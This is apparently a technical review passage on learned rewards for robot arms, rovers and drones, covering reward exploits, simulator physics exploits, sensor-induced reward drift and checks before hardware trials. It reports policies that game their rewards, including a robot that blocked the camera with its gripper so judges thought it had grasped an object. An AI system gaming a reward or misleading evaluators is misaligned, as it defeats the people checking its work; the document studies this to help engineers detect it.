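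In a second simulated task, the arm had to stack a bright red cube on a block and ignore a decoy cube. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so stacking the decoy more often meant stacking the target less often. Wrong-object stacks therefore had to be compared with successful stacks, unlike in the first task. Luo and colleagues tested three arrangements of the cubes and predicted before training that Robometer would cause problems in only one. In that arrangement, wrong-object stacks rose from 20% to 69%. In the other two, they fell from 18% to zero.

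The check gave the right answer in all nine studies that fine-tuned the whole action-generating network, and the researchers made seven of the nine predictions before training. The formula only approximates real fine-tuning, because it reweights behavior the policy already has, while training can also create new behavior. The check needed 120 to 512 runs of the policy, about a tenth or less of the number used in one training run. Without a simulator to supply the labels, a person can label the runs by watching the videos.

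A reward that passes with one starting policy may fail with another. In the three-outcome example, suppose the policy already succeeded in 80% of runs, opened the wrong drawer in 15% and failed in other ways in 5%. The average reward would be 0.62. Wrong-drawer runs earn 0.60, which is below that average, so weak optimization would make them slightly rarer.

### Removing the credit for the wrong object

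Luo and colleagues also found a fix that needs no labels. After each simulated run, they restored the scene at each of the eight video frames that Robometer scores. They moved every object the instruction didn't name back to its starting position, then rendered the frames again for Robometer to score. For example, if the arm had pulled out the upper drawer by mistake, the new frames showed that drawer unmoved. The average score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27.

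Training on this *re-rendered reward* raised success on the simulated drawer task by 14.1 points (±4.1) and changed wrong-object failures by only 1.9 points (±3.7), similar to the results of ground-truth training. In the troublesome stacking arrangement, it eliminated wrong-object stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, policies trained on the re-rendered reward opened the wrong drawer in 13 of 120 trials, compared with 29 for the original Robometer policies. The two sets of policies succeeded about equally often.

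Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not help. A simpler rule that gave no reward if any unnamed object moved more than 1 mm did not help either. The starting policy had nudged another drawer at least that far in 85 of its 88 successes, and training on the rule cut successes to 25.

The repair stops the policy from earning credit for moving the wrong object, but it also hides any harm the robot does in the process. An arm that opened the right drawer and knocked over a glass would get full reward, because the new frames would show the glass upright. The repair also wouldn't suit an instruction such as "clear the table", which names none of the objects the robot should move.

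The hardware evidence covers one drawer task, one arm and three training runs per reward, and the interval is wide. The starting policy was weak, so training had many low-scoring failures to convert. The real cabinet and cameras closely matched the simulated ones, and with a worse match the arm might have opened fewer drawers of either kind.

### Exploiting errors in simulated physics

A policy can also score well by exploiting the simulator's errors. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting overestimate of performance *simulation optimization bias* and warn that such behavior can damage the robot. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes virtual creatures that evolved to swim by exploiting a crude method of calculating motion.

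In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) optimized a small four-legged robot's gait in simulation for the distance covered in ten seconds. Over ten repetitions, the best gaits covered an average of 1,294 mm in simulation but only 411 mm on the real robot. The main cause was the simulator's poor model of how feet slip.

The gait had two adjustable parameters, so the researchers could measure how well it worked across their whole range, with 5,500 tests on the real robot and 5,500 in simulation. Some settings that scored highly in simulation worked very badly on the real robot, but others worked well in both. The researchers then used about ten real tests per optimization to learn for which settings the simulator was accurate, and favored gaits with those settings. The resulting gaits covered similar distances in simulation and reality, and went farther on the real robot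 than gaits optimized only in simulation.

In *DrEureka* (2024), Ma, Liang and colleagues had GPT-4 write rewards for a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. They note that policies can often raise their simulation scores by overexerting the motors. A policy trained without safety terms or randomization did not walk at all on the real robot. When they also asked GPT-4 to reward steady, smooth movement, the robot reached 1.21 meters per second, still without randomization.

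Simulators learned from data have the same weakness. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes simulators trained on 10,000 recorded steps of walking, none of which included a fall. Policies trained in several of these simulators fell in at most 0.2% of runs there, but fell every time in a separate physics simulator.

On hardware, a physics exploit usually causes a competence failure. The robot slips, falls or stalls because the real world lacks the simulator error that the exploit relies on. A reward exploit may still work, because it needs only a physically possible action that the reward overrates. Making the simulator's physics more accurate would therefore remove only physics exploits. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a robot that learned to hold its gripper between the camera and an object, so that the people judging it thought it had grasped the object. The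 same trick could work with a real camera in the same position.

### Checks before hardware trials

1. **Label failures by type, before and after training.** Separate competence failures, objective failures and simulator faults. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, found that a simulator sometimes threw a correctly placed object out of its container because it detected a false overlap. On five container tasks, 40 of one policy's 44 failures included a fault of this kind.
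2. **Compare against a ground-truth reward.** Train the same starting policy on it for the same number of attempts. If an objective failure grows only under the learned reward, fix that reward first.
3. **Inspect the highest-scoring failures.** In Luo and colleagues' second drawer study, 13 of the 16 runs that Robometer scored highest, out of nearly 21,000, were wrong-object failures.
4. **Run the policy in a second physics engine.** A sharp drop in performance, or motors constantly at their limits, suggests a physics exploit. A reward exploit may pass this test, so count wrong-object failures here too.

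## Testing a learned reward on real sensor data

A learned reward can pass all these checks in simulation and still score real runs differently, because it depends on sensor readings. Suppose the rover is two meters from the orange flag in both the simulated yard and the real one. Low sun washes out the real camera image, and the score drops from 0.8 to 0.5 although the rover is equally close, an example of reward drift. The wrong-drawer problem in *CRITICHACK* had a different cause, since Robometer already scored the wrong drawer too highly in simulation.

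Drift matters only when the robot plans with the reward or keeps learning from it, or when engineers use it to grade real trials.

### How real sensors change the scores

*STRONG-VLA* (2026), a paper on robot policies under disturbed inputs, lists common problems with real cameras, including sensor noise, changing light, dirty lenses, miscalibration and the robot's own arm blocking the view. Blur needs special attention because it depends on the robot's behavior. If the learned reward gives blurred images lower scores, a drone that keeps training on it could learn to fly slowly, even though nobody told it to.

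Other sensors can distort the reward in different ways. Depth cameras often return nothing from shiny surfaces, and a reward may treat the gap as open space. An inertial unit with a small bias can measure a level drone as tilted, so a reward that penalizes tilt would lower the drone's score at every step. Delays can also cause errors, because the learning algorithm may credit a score that arrives three steps late to the wrong action.

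In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), six robot policies succeeded in 95% of simulated runs on average when the lighting changed, but in only 58% when the camera viewpoint changed. Learned rewards might respond differently, but it probably makes sense to test them on changes in camera viewpoint before changes in lighting.

### Offset, scale and ranking

Suppose drift multiplies the score of every step by k and then adds b. Over a run of N steps, ignoring discounting,

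real return = k × simulated return + b × N

Here b is a constant offset, and k is a scale factor. The offset's total effect depends on N, so b can change which run scores best.

For example, a drone loses 0.1 per step until it reaches its goal, which pays 5 and ends the run. Now suppose the real sensors add 0.2 to every step:

| Behavior | Return in simulation | Return with real sensors |
|---|---|---|
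| Reach the goal in 20 steps | 5 − 2 = 3 | about 7 |
| Hover for 100 steps | −10 | 10 |

Hovering now earns more total reward than arriving. This happens with any offset above about 0.16, because the offset added over the 80 extra steps then exceeds the original difference of 13. A drone that kept learning from this reward could fly well but learn never to arrive, which is an objective failure.

A negative offset can instead reward ending the flight early. Suppose the drone can also crash after two steps, with a penalty of 3. In simulation, crashing returns −3.2. If the real sensor data lowers the reward by 0.4 per step, reaching the goal returns −5 and crashing returns −4, so the drone gets a higher return by crashing.

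The same offsets would be harmless if every run lasted 100 steps, because each run would gain or lose the same total. They are also harmless when a planner compares only options of equal length.

A change of scale alone doesn't affect the choice, because halving every score still leaves reaching the goal (1.5) above hovering (−5). It can affect the choice when engineers combine the learned score with something that doesn't shrink with it. Suppose the rover's planner subtracts 1 point per meter traveled and a learned penalty of 6 for passing close to a person. A detour that adds 4 m then scores better than passing close. If poor images halve the penalty to 3, the rover passes close to the person instead. A fixed cutoff causes similar problems, for example if the rover stops only when the score reaches 0.8 and real scores never get that high.

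A change in ranking is harder to repair. If glare makes a patch of wall score higher than the flag, multiplying the reward by a positive k and adding b can't restore the correct order. The error changes behavior only when the robot has to choose between the two, so a tester needs to know which alternatives the robot will face.

Engineers can reduce the harm from an offset by rewarding changes in a progress score instead of the score itself, as in potential shaping. With a discount factor of 0.99, adding 0.2 to every score then changes each step's reward by only −0.002. In the hovering example, they could also cap the reward at zero for every step before the goal, because no such step should have a positive reward. The drone would then receive a return of 5 for reaching the goal and 0 for hovering, although it would gain little extra reward for arriving sooner.

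### What tests on real recordings have found

Measuring drift from simulation to hardware requires knowing the correct score on hardware, which is often unknown. In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on simulated images from 24 standard robot arm tasks and a replica of their own lab. The model takes two camera images and a description of the goal. On new simulated data, it correctly ordered more than 80% of pairs of situations whose true rewards differed by a moderate amount.

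To test the model on real data, the researchers recorded expert runs of a Franka arm picking up a cube and plotted the predicted rewards. They had no true rewards for the real arm, so they could judge the curves only by eye. Sensible curves are encouraging but don't provide an error rate. The model also learned only to order pairs, so the zero point and scale of its scores are arbitrary.

Testing a learned reward only on successful runs can also miss false positives. In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained two rewards, a neural network and a short program, on the same five successful demonstrations of each simulated task. On successful runs alone, the network looked slightly better, since its scores had a correlation of 0.99 with progress, against 0.97 for the program. But when the researchers mixed in partial successes and random runs, the network's ranking matched the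 true one less well than the program's did, at 0.60 against 0.80.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,831 test examples from real recordings of 14 types of robot. Each example had a progress score from 1 to 5 that a person had checked. Their best model, trained mostly on real recordings, was off by an average of 0.67 points. The error ranged from 0.10 on one pick-and-place dataset to 1.39 on a dataset from a two-armed robot. Those datasets differ in robot, task and camera, so the range doesn't isolate the effect of the sensors.

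Different kinds of error can also produce the same average absolute error. A model that scores every run one point too high has an average absolute error of 1 but still ranks the runs correctly. A model that scores half the runs one point too high and the other half one point too low has the same average, but it may rank some runs in the wrong order.

The individual mistakes are more informative. Lee and colleagues describe three by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics:

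- It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left a drawer closed.
- It gave 2 out of 5 to an attempt that opened the drawer.
- It gave 5 out of 5 to an arm that was apparently still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it was supposed to put it.

When the researchers asked the model to describe the first video, it described the gripper grasping the handle and pulling. It identified the objects correctly but gave the usual ending rather than what the video showed.

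Lee and colleagues then trained a real arm with three sources of reward, using the same learning algorithm and the same amount of practice. Each figure is the success rate over 20 trials:

| Source of reward | Put monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The person's labels play the same role as the ground-truth reward in the drawer study, so most of the shortfall with Gemini is probably due to its scoring errors. The gap between 80% and 90% could easily be chance. The table doesn't show how many failures were objective failures. The results also don't measure drift from simulation, because neither model learned mainly from simulated images.

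### Unstable scores without any sensor change

Some reward models give the same recording different scores when the instruction is reworded. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards*, built the benchmark RoboRMBench from 2,390 real-robot recordings and 21,673 paraphrased instructions. In one example, a model gave the same run 1 out of 5 for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and 5 out of 5 for "After picking radish, place in pink bowl."

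A model contradicted itself on a recording if it gave a failing score of 1 or 2 under one wording and a passing score of 4 or 5 under another. The hardest paraphrases turned a description of an action into a description of its result, or the reverse. With these, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite contradicted itself on 61% of recordings and GPT-5.1 on 30%, compared with 9% and 11% for the two RoboReward models. Larger models were not reliably more consistent, and neither were models that reasoned before answering.

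Consistent models were not always accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely gave contradictory answers when the paraphrases only replaced words with synonyms, but its scores were off by about one point on average. Still, models with fewer contradictions were generally better at picking the run with more real progress. The larger RoboReward model chose correctly in 86% of pairs, compared with 61% for the worst model tested.

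Averaging scores over several wordings reduced the contradictions but did not eliminate them. Penalizing disagreement between paraphrases during training worked better. In one small model, it cut the contradiction rate on the hardest paraphrases from 20% to 6%, and accuracy improved too.

This instability can look like drift if an engineer rewords the instruction between the simulated and real tests, so the wording has to stay fixed. An engineer could use the same method to test the effect of sensor changes, by keeping the run and the wording fixed, varying the exposure or noise in the images, and counting how often the score crosses from failing to passing.

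### Rewards that ignore appearance

Another approach is to make the reward less sensitive to irrelevant details. In *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to separate the task-relevant parts of a video from the rest. The model then rewards movement that increasingly resembles normal progress on the task. They report that irrelevant visual changes have little effect on its scores. On 12 simulated arm tasks, policies trained with this reward succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 65% for policies trained with ReWiND, the best competing learned reward.

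*Beyond Pixels* describes FLORA, a method that scores tracked motion instead of pixels. FLORA finds the gripper and the relevant objects in the image, then tracks points on them in three dimensions. A language model writes a short program that turns their relative positions into a progress score, and a second algorithm tunes the program's numbers. The color of a box doesn't affect the score as long as the tracker still finds the box.

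Xu and colleagues tested this on a real Franka arm that had to open a box. They learned the reward once from five demonstrations, changed the scene, and used the same reward to train a new policy for 30 minutes in each version:

| Change | Successes with FLORA | Successes with ReWiND |
|---|---|---|
| Position shifted by 5 × 5 cm | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Position shifted by 10 × 10 cm | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
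| Camera angle changed by almost 45 degrees | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| First new box | 18 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Second new box | 17 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

This is good evidence that one reward can remain useful across different real scenes, but it covers only one task, and success rates don't show how much the individual scores changed. Xu and colleagues also note that the reward may degrade when something blocks the camera's view of an object. Regardless of sensor quality, FLORA penalizes an arm for pulling out a jammed peg to try again, even if a person would do the same, because it assumes that progress never needs to go backward.

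In *RARM*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) withhold the reward when the images are hard to interpret. Their model compares the last few frames with clips from one successful demonstration. The robot earns a point only if the best match is strong enough and lies further along the demonstration than before. In one pair of cloth-folding runs, the failed run earned half as much as the successful one with this confidence check, and 1.89 times as much without it. A threshold that is too strict blocks useful rewards, so engineers have to tune it against real successes as well as failures.

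A reward that works well on familiar objects may have no sensible score for new ones. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to infer the demonstrator's intent by contrasting the demonstrations with other runs. If a person packs a paintbrush, the inferred intent might be "pack art supplies". When the robot later encounters molding clay, GIFT treats the clay as a paintbrush and applies the old reward. It treats a toothbrush as irrelevant, even though a toothbrush looks more like a paintbrush than clay does.

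In simulation, with more than 50 unseen objects, GIFT predicted preferences better than matching by appearance or by name did. A program with a known goal generated those preferences. The real-robot test covered only two tasks on a Franka arm, with four candidate objects at a time. GIFT depends on another system to name the objects correctly. If a camera error causes a toothbrush to be labeled a "paintbrush", GIFT will reward packing it. GIFT also cannot yet abstain when the intent is uncertain.

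### Cost maps on off-road vehicles

Ground vehicles have used learned rewards with real sensors for years, in the form of *cost maps*. A cost map divides the ground around the vehicle into cells and assigns each a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed, for driving over it. The planner looks for the route with the lowest total cost. An error in the sensor data can change these costs and therefore where the vehicle goes.

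*Off-road Autonomous Vehicles Traversability Analysis and Trajectory Planning* (2019) describes several cost functions learned from maps made with a real lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. Some demonstrations came from a person's driving. Others assumed a more capable vehicle whose driver would go straight across dips and holes in the road, and these produced different costs. Drift is therefore hard to recognize from behavior alone, because a vehicle that crosses a ditch its new lidar missed looks just like one that learned from a bolder driver.

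In *CAMEL*, Viswanath, Sujit and Saripalli (2022) tested a learned cost map in a simulator, on field data and on a real rover, which drove through rough terrain without collisions. Avoiding collisions is a useful test of competence, but a rover can pass it and still take routes its demonstrator would have rejected.

Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues (2023) warn in *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation* that learned cost maps tend to make confident mistakes, and that researchers rarely test these maps by using them to control a real vehicle. Their method estimates how uncertain the costs are and lets engineers choose how much risk to accept. Changing the accepted level of risk noticeably altered how the vehicle behaved around slopes and tall grass. This setting could make a vehicle more careful on unfamiliar sensor data, provided the uncertainty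 estimate rises on such data.

There appears to be no published measurement of reward drift for drones, although one may exist under another name. Results from robot arms are a weak substitute because a drone's camera moves and vibrates with the vehicle, and the light can change completely during a single flight.

### A test before the reward runs on the robot

Engineers can test a reward on real data without using it to control a robot. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) tested automatically generated rewards this way. People remotely operated a real robot through successful and failed attempts at three tasks, and the rewards scored the successes higher about 96.5% of the time. The rewards used recorded movements as input, so the test did not cover camera images.

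The comparison used the average reward per step, which can miss an offset. In the drone example, reaching the goal still averages 0.35 per step with the real sensors and hovering averages 0.10, but hovering now has the higher total. A test should therefore add up rewards the same way the robot's planner or learning algorithm does.

A fuller procedure could go as follows:

1. **Collect a small set of labeled real runs.** Include successes, stalls, wrong goals, near misses and long periods of doing nothing. Save the raw sensor data so that the runs can be scored again later.
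2. **Pair some situations with the simulator.** Put the real robot at several measured positions, recreate them in simulation and compare the scores.
3. **Measure ranking accuracy by failure type.** Compare successes with each kind of failure separately, as in the drawer study.
4. **Check calibration.** Among pairs that the model orders with 90% confidence, about 90% should be in the right order.
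5. **Measure ensemble disagreement.** Train several copies of the reward from different random starting points and see how much their scores differ on real data.
6. **Repeat after any sensor change.** This includes a new lens, a moved camera, different exposure settings and updated sensor software.

The individual differences in step 2 matter more than their average. If the real scores are higher by 0.19, 0.20 and 0.21 at three positions, subtracting 0.2 is a reasonable correction. If they are higher by 0.6, 0 and 0, the average is the same, but subtracting 0.2 makes two correct scores wrong and leaves the third too high.

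Krack and colleagues calibrated the model by converting the gap between two scores into a probability that the first situation was better. On simulated data, those probabilities were off by an average of 4.3 percentage points after they fitted one parameter, and by 0.1 after a more flexible fit. Engineers would have to repeat the check with labels from real runs, fitting on some runs and testing on others. Calibration can lower the model's confidence about a doubtful pair, but it can't correct the order of a pair the model ranked wrongly.

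Ensemble disagreement needs no labels, so engineers can also monitor it continuously on the robot. Suppose they set an alarm level that disagreement exceeds on only 5% of simulated frames. If it exceeds that level on 30% of real frames, the real images are probably unfamiliar to the models. Low disagreement is weaker evidence, because the models all learned from the same data and may misread glare in the same way.

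The results then determine how the robot may use the reward:

| Result on real data | Decision |
|---|---|
| Successes rank above every type of failure, and confidence is accurate | Allow use under the tested conditions, with separate safety limits |
| Scores differ by a steady offset or scale | Correct them and repeat the test on new runs |
| One type of failure ranks too high | Keep the reward off the robot until retraining or an added check fixes it |
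| The copies disagree on many real frames | Withhold the reward in those cases and label more runs |

The engineers should set the pass marks before they see the results, with stricter marks for errors that could cause more harm. Scoring a drive close to a pedestrian above a detour is a more serious error than confusing two similar packages. A small set of runs can expose a common problem but can't rule out a rare one, so the 1.5-meter limit around people should not depend on the learned reward.

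Between full tests, the rover could stop at the same few marked spots each morning and score its sensor readings. A sudden shift in the scores at every spot suggests a problem with a sensor, while a shift at one spot may just mean someone has moved a bench.

Continued learning needs more frequent checks than planning with a fixed reward. As the policy changes, the robot starts to behave in ways that the original test runs did not include. People should therefore keep labeling a sample of new runs, especially those with the highest scores, and stop the learning if wrong goals start to appear.

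## Results on flying robots

Drones provide some of the most striking examples of policies that moved from a simulator to hardware without retraining. Most of these examples are weak evidence about human intentions, because the drones learned from algorithms rather than human demonstrations. *HyperDrone* (Eschmann and Loianno, 2026) notes that imitating people has become a dominant way to train robot arms and legged robots but has not spread as widely to flying robots. Drone researchers more often use privileged experts.

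One likely reason is that a program can outfly a person. Kaufmann and colleagues note that their acrobatics method can teach maneuvers that challenge even the best human pilots. Loquercio and colleagues used human pilots as competitors for their racing drone, not as demonstrators.

Many flying tasks also have goals that are easy to write down. A drone crossing a forest has to get through without hitting a tree, and nearly every failure will come from a lack of skill rather than from competently pursuing the wrong goal. A high success rate in the forest is therefore little evidence about whether a drone would keep a pilot's habit of staying away from people's windows.

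### A reward learned from one person's preferences

The closest case to a human objective on a real drone comes from Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*. They trained a drone to fly continuous power loops, which are vertical circles, by asking a person to compare flights instead of demonstrating one:

1. The drone tries out varied movements in a simulator.
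2. The person watches pairs of 1.25-second clips and picks the better one in each.
3. Five small neural networks learn rewards that reproduce those choices.
4. The policy practices against the learned reward, which produces new clips, and the process returns to step 2.

The average score of this ensemble serves as the reward at each moment of a flight, and the networks' disagreement measures its uncertainty. If two clips have total scores μ₁ and μ₂ with uncertainties σ₁ and σ₂, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

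P(first preferred) = Φ( (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A lead of 2 points gives a 92% chance if both uncertainties are 1, but only 68% if both are 3. During training, the drone also earns a small random bonus wherever the networks disagree, so it explores movements that the person hasn't yet judged.

One annotator viewed 1,064 pairs and gave 1,000 usable answers, including 76 ties. Labeling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The annotator then chose which version of the policy to fly.

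The same person had earlier written a reward for this maneuver by hand. It favors speed around a target circle and penalizes leaving the circle's plane and giving jerky commands. The table compares its verdicts with the annotator's:

| | Annotator preferred first clip | Annotator preferred second clip | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward preferred first clip | 323 | 167 | 37 |
| Hand-written reward preferred second clip | 196 | 238 | 39 |

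Excluding ties, the two agreed on 561 of 924 pairs, or 60.7%, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Merk and colleagues conclude that people judge a maneuver as a whole, by its smoothness, timing and look, and that a step-by-step formula misses much of this.

That is probably part of the explanation. Carelessness alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement, since an annotator who wanted exactly what the formula measures would have had to pick the wrong clip 39% of the time. But the researchers deliberately included pairs on which the networks disagreed, and many of those may have been close calls. The annotator also saw the drone's path from only one viewpoint and couldn't see the jerkiness of its commands, which the formula penalizes. So some of the disagreement may be about things the annotator would have cared about if the clips had shown them.

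Merk and colleagues tested four policies on a real 220-gram drone without further training. One had learned from the hand-written reward and one from the human annotator's preferences. The other two had learned from a simulated annotator that always preferred the clip with the higher hand-written reward. All four flew continuous power loops. Another policy, trained only on human preferences, flew a vertical figure eight, a maneuver that had no hand-written reward.

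This shows that a policy trained on human preferences can transfer, but not that the preferences themselves transferred, because a policy trained on a formula that often disagreed with the annotator passed the same test. Merk and colleagues report no human ratings of the real flights and no count of attempts or crashes. They suggest that preferences could let non-experts teach a drone new skills, but their only annotator was an expert.

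The researchers could fill the main gap fairly easily by filming all four policies on the real drone and having the annotator compare the clips without knowing which policy flew. If the annotator preferred the human-trained policy in 80% of simulated pairs but in only 55% of real ones, much of what that person wanted would have been lost in the move to the real drone, even if the drone completed every loop.

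In the study's headline result, which used the simulated annotator, the method reached 88.4% of the score of a policy trained directly on the hand-written reward, compared with 55.2% for an earlier preference method. These percentages measure how well each method recovers a known formula, so they don't measure how closely it matches a person either.

### Drones that learn from human pilots

Copying human pilots is an older idea. *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (2012) describes a drone that learned to avoid trees by imitating a human pilot. The pilot turned away from trees early, so most of the recordings showed straight flight with trees off to the side, and the researchers used DAgger to collect examples of more useful situations. In *Learn by Observation*, Fan, Chu and colleagues (2020) taught a drone to patrol using videos of a person navigating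 on the ground. Both projects used real footage, so neither tests transfer from simulation to a real drone.

*UAV-Flow++* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined real and simulated demonstrations. Licensed pilots, each with more than 800 hours of experience, flew 30,692 short maneuvers on real drones, such as circling a car or landing beside a landmark. They watched only the drone's camera feed, so they did not see more than the drone did. Another 10,109 demonstrations came from a simulated campus, where people flew the complex maneuvers and scripts generated the simple ones.

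The policy first learned to imitate about 20,000 of these flights, roughly half of them real. It then trained on four maneuvers in the simulator, with a reward for completing each one as instructed. Its overall success rate on 273 simulated test flights rose from 76% to 93%.

Yang and colleagues also measured how closely each flight followed a reference path:

similarity = exp(−D / L)

D is the total mismatch between the two paths after an algorithm lines them up, and L is the length of the reference path. Identical paths score 1, and a mismatch as large as the path itself scores 0.37. The four practiced maneuvers changed as follows:

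| Maneuver | Success before practice | Success after | Similarity before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass an object | 55% | 91% | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Land | 75% | 97% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Approach an object | 58% | 90% | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Rotate | 24% | 100% | 0.33 | 0.66 |

On three of the four maneuvers, the drone completed the task more often but flew less like the reference. Average similarity over all the test flights still rose slightly, from 0.40 to 0.42, because it improved for rotation and for maneuvers outside the practice set. A standard version of the same training algorithm succeeded slightly less often overall (92%) but stayed closer to the reference paths on those three maneuvers.

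A fall in similarity may be harmless, since pilots fly the same instruction in different ways and a reference path may come from a script. Similarity may also fall because practice made the policy lose habits that the task score doesn't measure. For example, a pilot might swing wide around a parked car, while the score depends only on whether the drone passes on the correct side and stops in the right place. Comparing how close the pilots and the policy fly to each object would help distinguish these explanations.

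All of these measurements come from the simulator. Yang and colleagues show examples of real drones passing a tree, approaching a sign and circling a tree, but they don't report success rates. The training data included thousands of real flights, so these examples aren't zero-shot transfers.

Sun, Si and colleagues (2026) report real failure rates in *AutoFly*. Their drone had to find a named object beyond a field of obstacles, given only a rough direction. Having people fly enough demonstrations would have cost too much, so the researchers trained a separate agent by trial and error for each scene in the AirSim simulator. Those agents flew most of the demonstrations, and people flew the rest, some in simulation and about 1,000 on a real drone.

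A flight counted as a success if the drone came within 5 meters of the object and was heading toward it to within 15 degrees. Real results improved greatly as the researchers added simulated data:

| Test setting | Simulated flights in training | Real flights in training | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors | None | 1,000 | 10% | 40% |
| Indoors | 5,000 | 1,000 | 25% | 65% |
| Indoors | 10,000 | 1,000 | 60% | 30% |
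| Outdoors, among trees | 10,000 | 1,000 | 55% | 35% |

Collisions peaked in the middle of the indoor series, perhaps because a drone that gets farther has more to hit. (The number of test flights is unclear. Sun and colleagues mention 200 in total, but also 20 for each of ten objects in each setting, which would make 400.)

Success and collision rates don't show whether the drone ever flew competently to the wrong object, but the simulated tests suggest that it might have. When the target object was absent from training, success fell from 52% to 36%, while collisions rose only from 23% to 25%. Most of the extra failures therefore ended without a crash. The drone may have missed the object or stopped short, or it may have committed an objective failure by flying to one of the three to five decoys in each scene.

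### Fast flight with privileged experts

*Learning Agile, Vision-based Drone Flight* (Scaramuzza and Kaufmann, 2023) summarizes a project on high-speed flight in the wild. A network learned to copy a privileged expert entirely in simulation. Its input was a depth image computed from two cameras, and the researchers added realistic sensor noise in the simulator. Without any real-world training, the drone flew at 10 meters per second through dense forest, over snow-covered ground, and around derailed trains and collapsed buildings.

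The range of places is impressive evidence of competence, although the overview gives no trial counts or failure rates. Success meant flying without collisions. Scaramuzza and Kaufmann also wrote that their drones still fell short of professional pilots. Later in 2023, a racing policy trained mainly in simulation beat world champions, but it learned by trial and error rather than from human flying.

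Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate Imitation Learning for Event-based Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments*, replaced the ordinary camera with an *event camera*. Each pixel of such a camera reports only changes in brightness, within less than a millisecond, so fast motion causes little blur. Simulating this sensor is slow, which makes DAgger-style training expensive. The researchers avoided most of the cost in two stages:

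1. A network learned from a fixed set of simulated event recordings to copy a privileged expert, which knew the distance to the nearest obstacle in each of ten directions. The network also learned to estimate distances from real event recordings made on a car, a walking robot and a drone.
2. A lightweight stand-in, which received exact positions instead of events, then practiced in the simulator. The two networks shared the part that chooses actions, so the practice improved both.

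The second stage took 1.9 hours, compared with 52 hours when the simulator had to generate events throughout.

The real drone completed all five test flights, one on each of five indoor courses with up to ten obstacles, and reached 9.8 meters per second. An external tracking system supplied its position and speed. This probably mattered a great deal, because removing that information in simulation cut the success rate from 100% to 50%.

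Five successful flights out of five is encouraging but doesn't rule out a high failure rate. A drone that crashes on one flight in four would still complete five in a row 24% of the time. Messikommer and colleagues also didn't fly the weaker policies, because crashes at this speed destroy expensive cameras. That was sensible, but it means nobody knows whether the policies would rank the same on hardware as in simulation.

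The engineers defined good flying for the expert with a reward that favored speed in the commanded direction and smooth commands, and penalized flying close to obstacles. The study reports the real drone's crashes and speed, but not how far it stayed from obstacles. Measuring that distance would show whether the expert's tendency to keep away from obstacles transferred to the real drone along with its skill.

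*PILOT* (2026) is a more recent outdoor example, and its policy also learned from a privileged expert. The policy flew a drone zero-shot in one indoor space and two outdoor environments, including a natural wood, using a depth camera with a range of about 7 meters. In the indoor test, the drone passed doorways and boxes to reach a goal 6.5 meters away. The researchers present these flights as showing that the approach is feasible in the places they tested, and state explicitly that the flights are not a guarantee.

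### When a drone can fly well and still be wrong

In *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks*, Quach, Chahine and colleagues (2024) used a task in which a wrong choice is easy to identify. A drone had to fly up to a colored target, hover, and turn left if the target was red or right if it was blue.

The researchers copied a real room into simulation from 430 phone photos, using *Gaussian splatting*, which represents a scene as millions of soft colored blobs and can draw it from any angle. They added a red ball and a blue ball, and a scripted controller demonstrated the task. Many demonstrations began with the ball near the edge of the image, so the data included recoveries from a poor approach.

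They compared two kinds of network with memory. A *liquid* network has an internal state that changes continuously over time, so it can handle camera frames that arrive at irregular intervals. The other, an LSTM, is a standard design that assumes regular steps. The results cover 100 simulated runs and 40 runs in each real setting, with colored cardboard disks as the real targets:

| Network | Simulated room | Same room, real drone | Outdoor lawn |
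|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid, irregular frames | 96% | 75% | 50% |
| LSTM | 72% | 12.5% | 0% |

A run counted as a success only if the drone turned the correct way, so the success rate depends on both flying skill and whether the drone did what the engineers intended, and it doesn't separate the two. Another liquid network, trained on three frames per second, succeeded on 17 of 20 blue targets in the real room but on only 5 of 20 red ones. A drone that always turned right would get every blue target and no red ones, so in some of the red failures the drone could have flown competently but turned the wrong way. They could also be failed approaches, if the red disk was harder to see. Counting wrong turns separately from missed approaches would show how many failures were of each kind.

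The best liquid network also completed an outdoor course of five targets in a row. At a 50% success rate per target, that would happen about 3% of the time, so the course was probably easier than the lawn test or the run was lucky.

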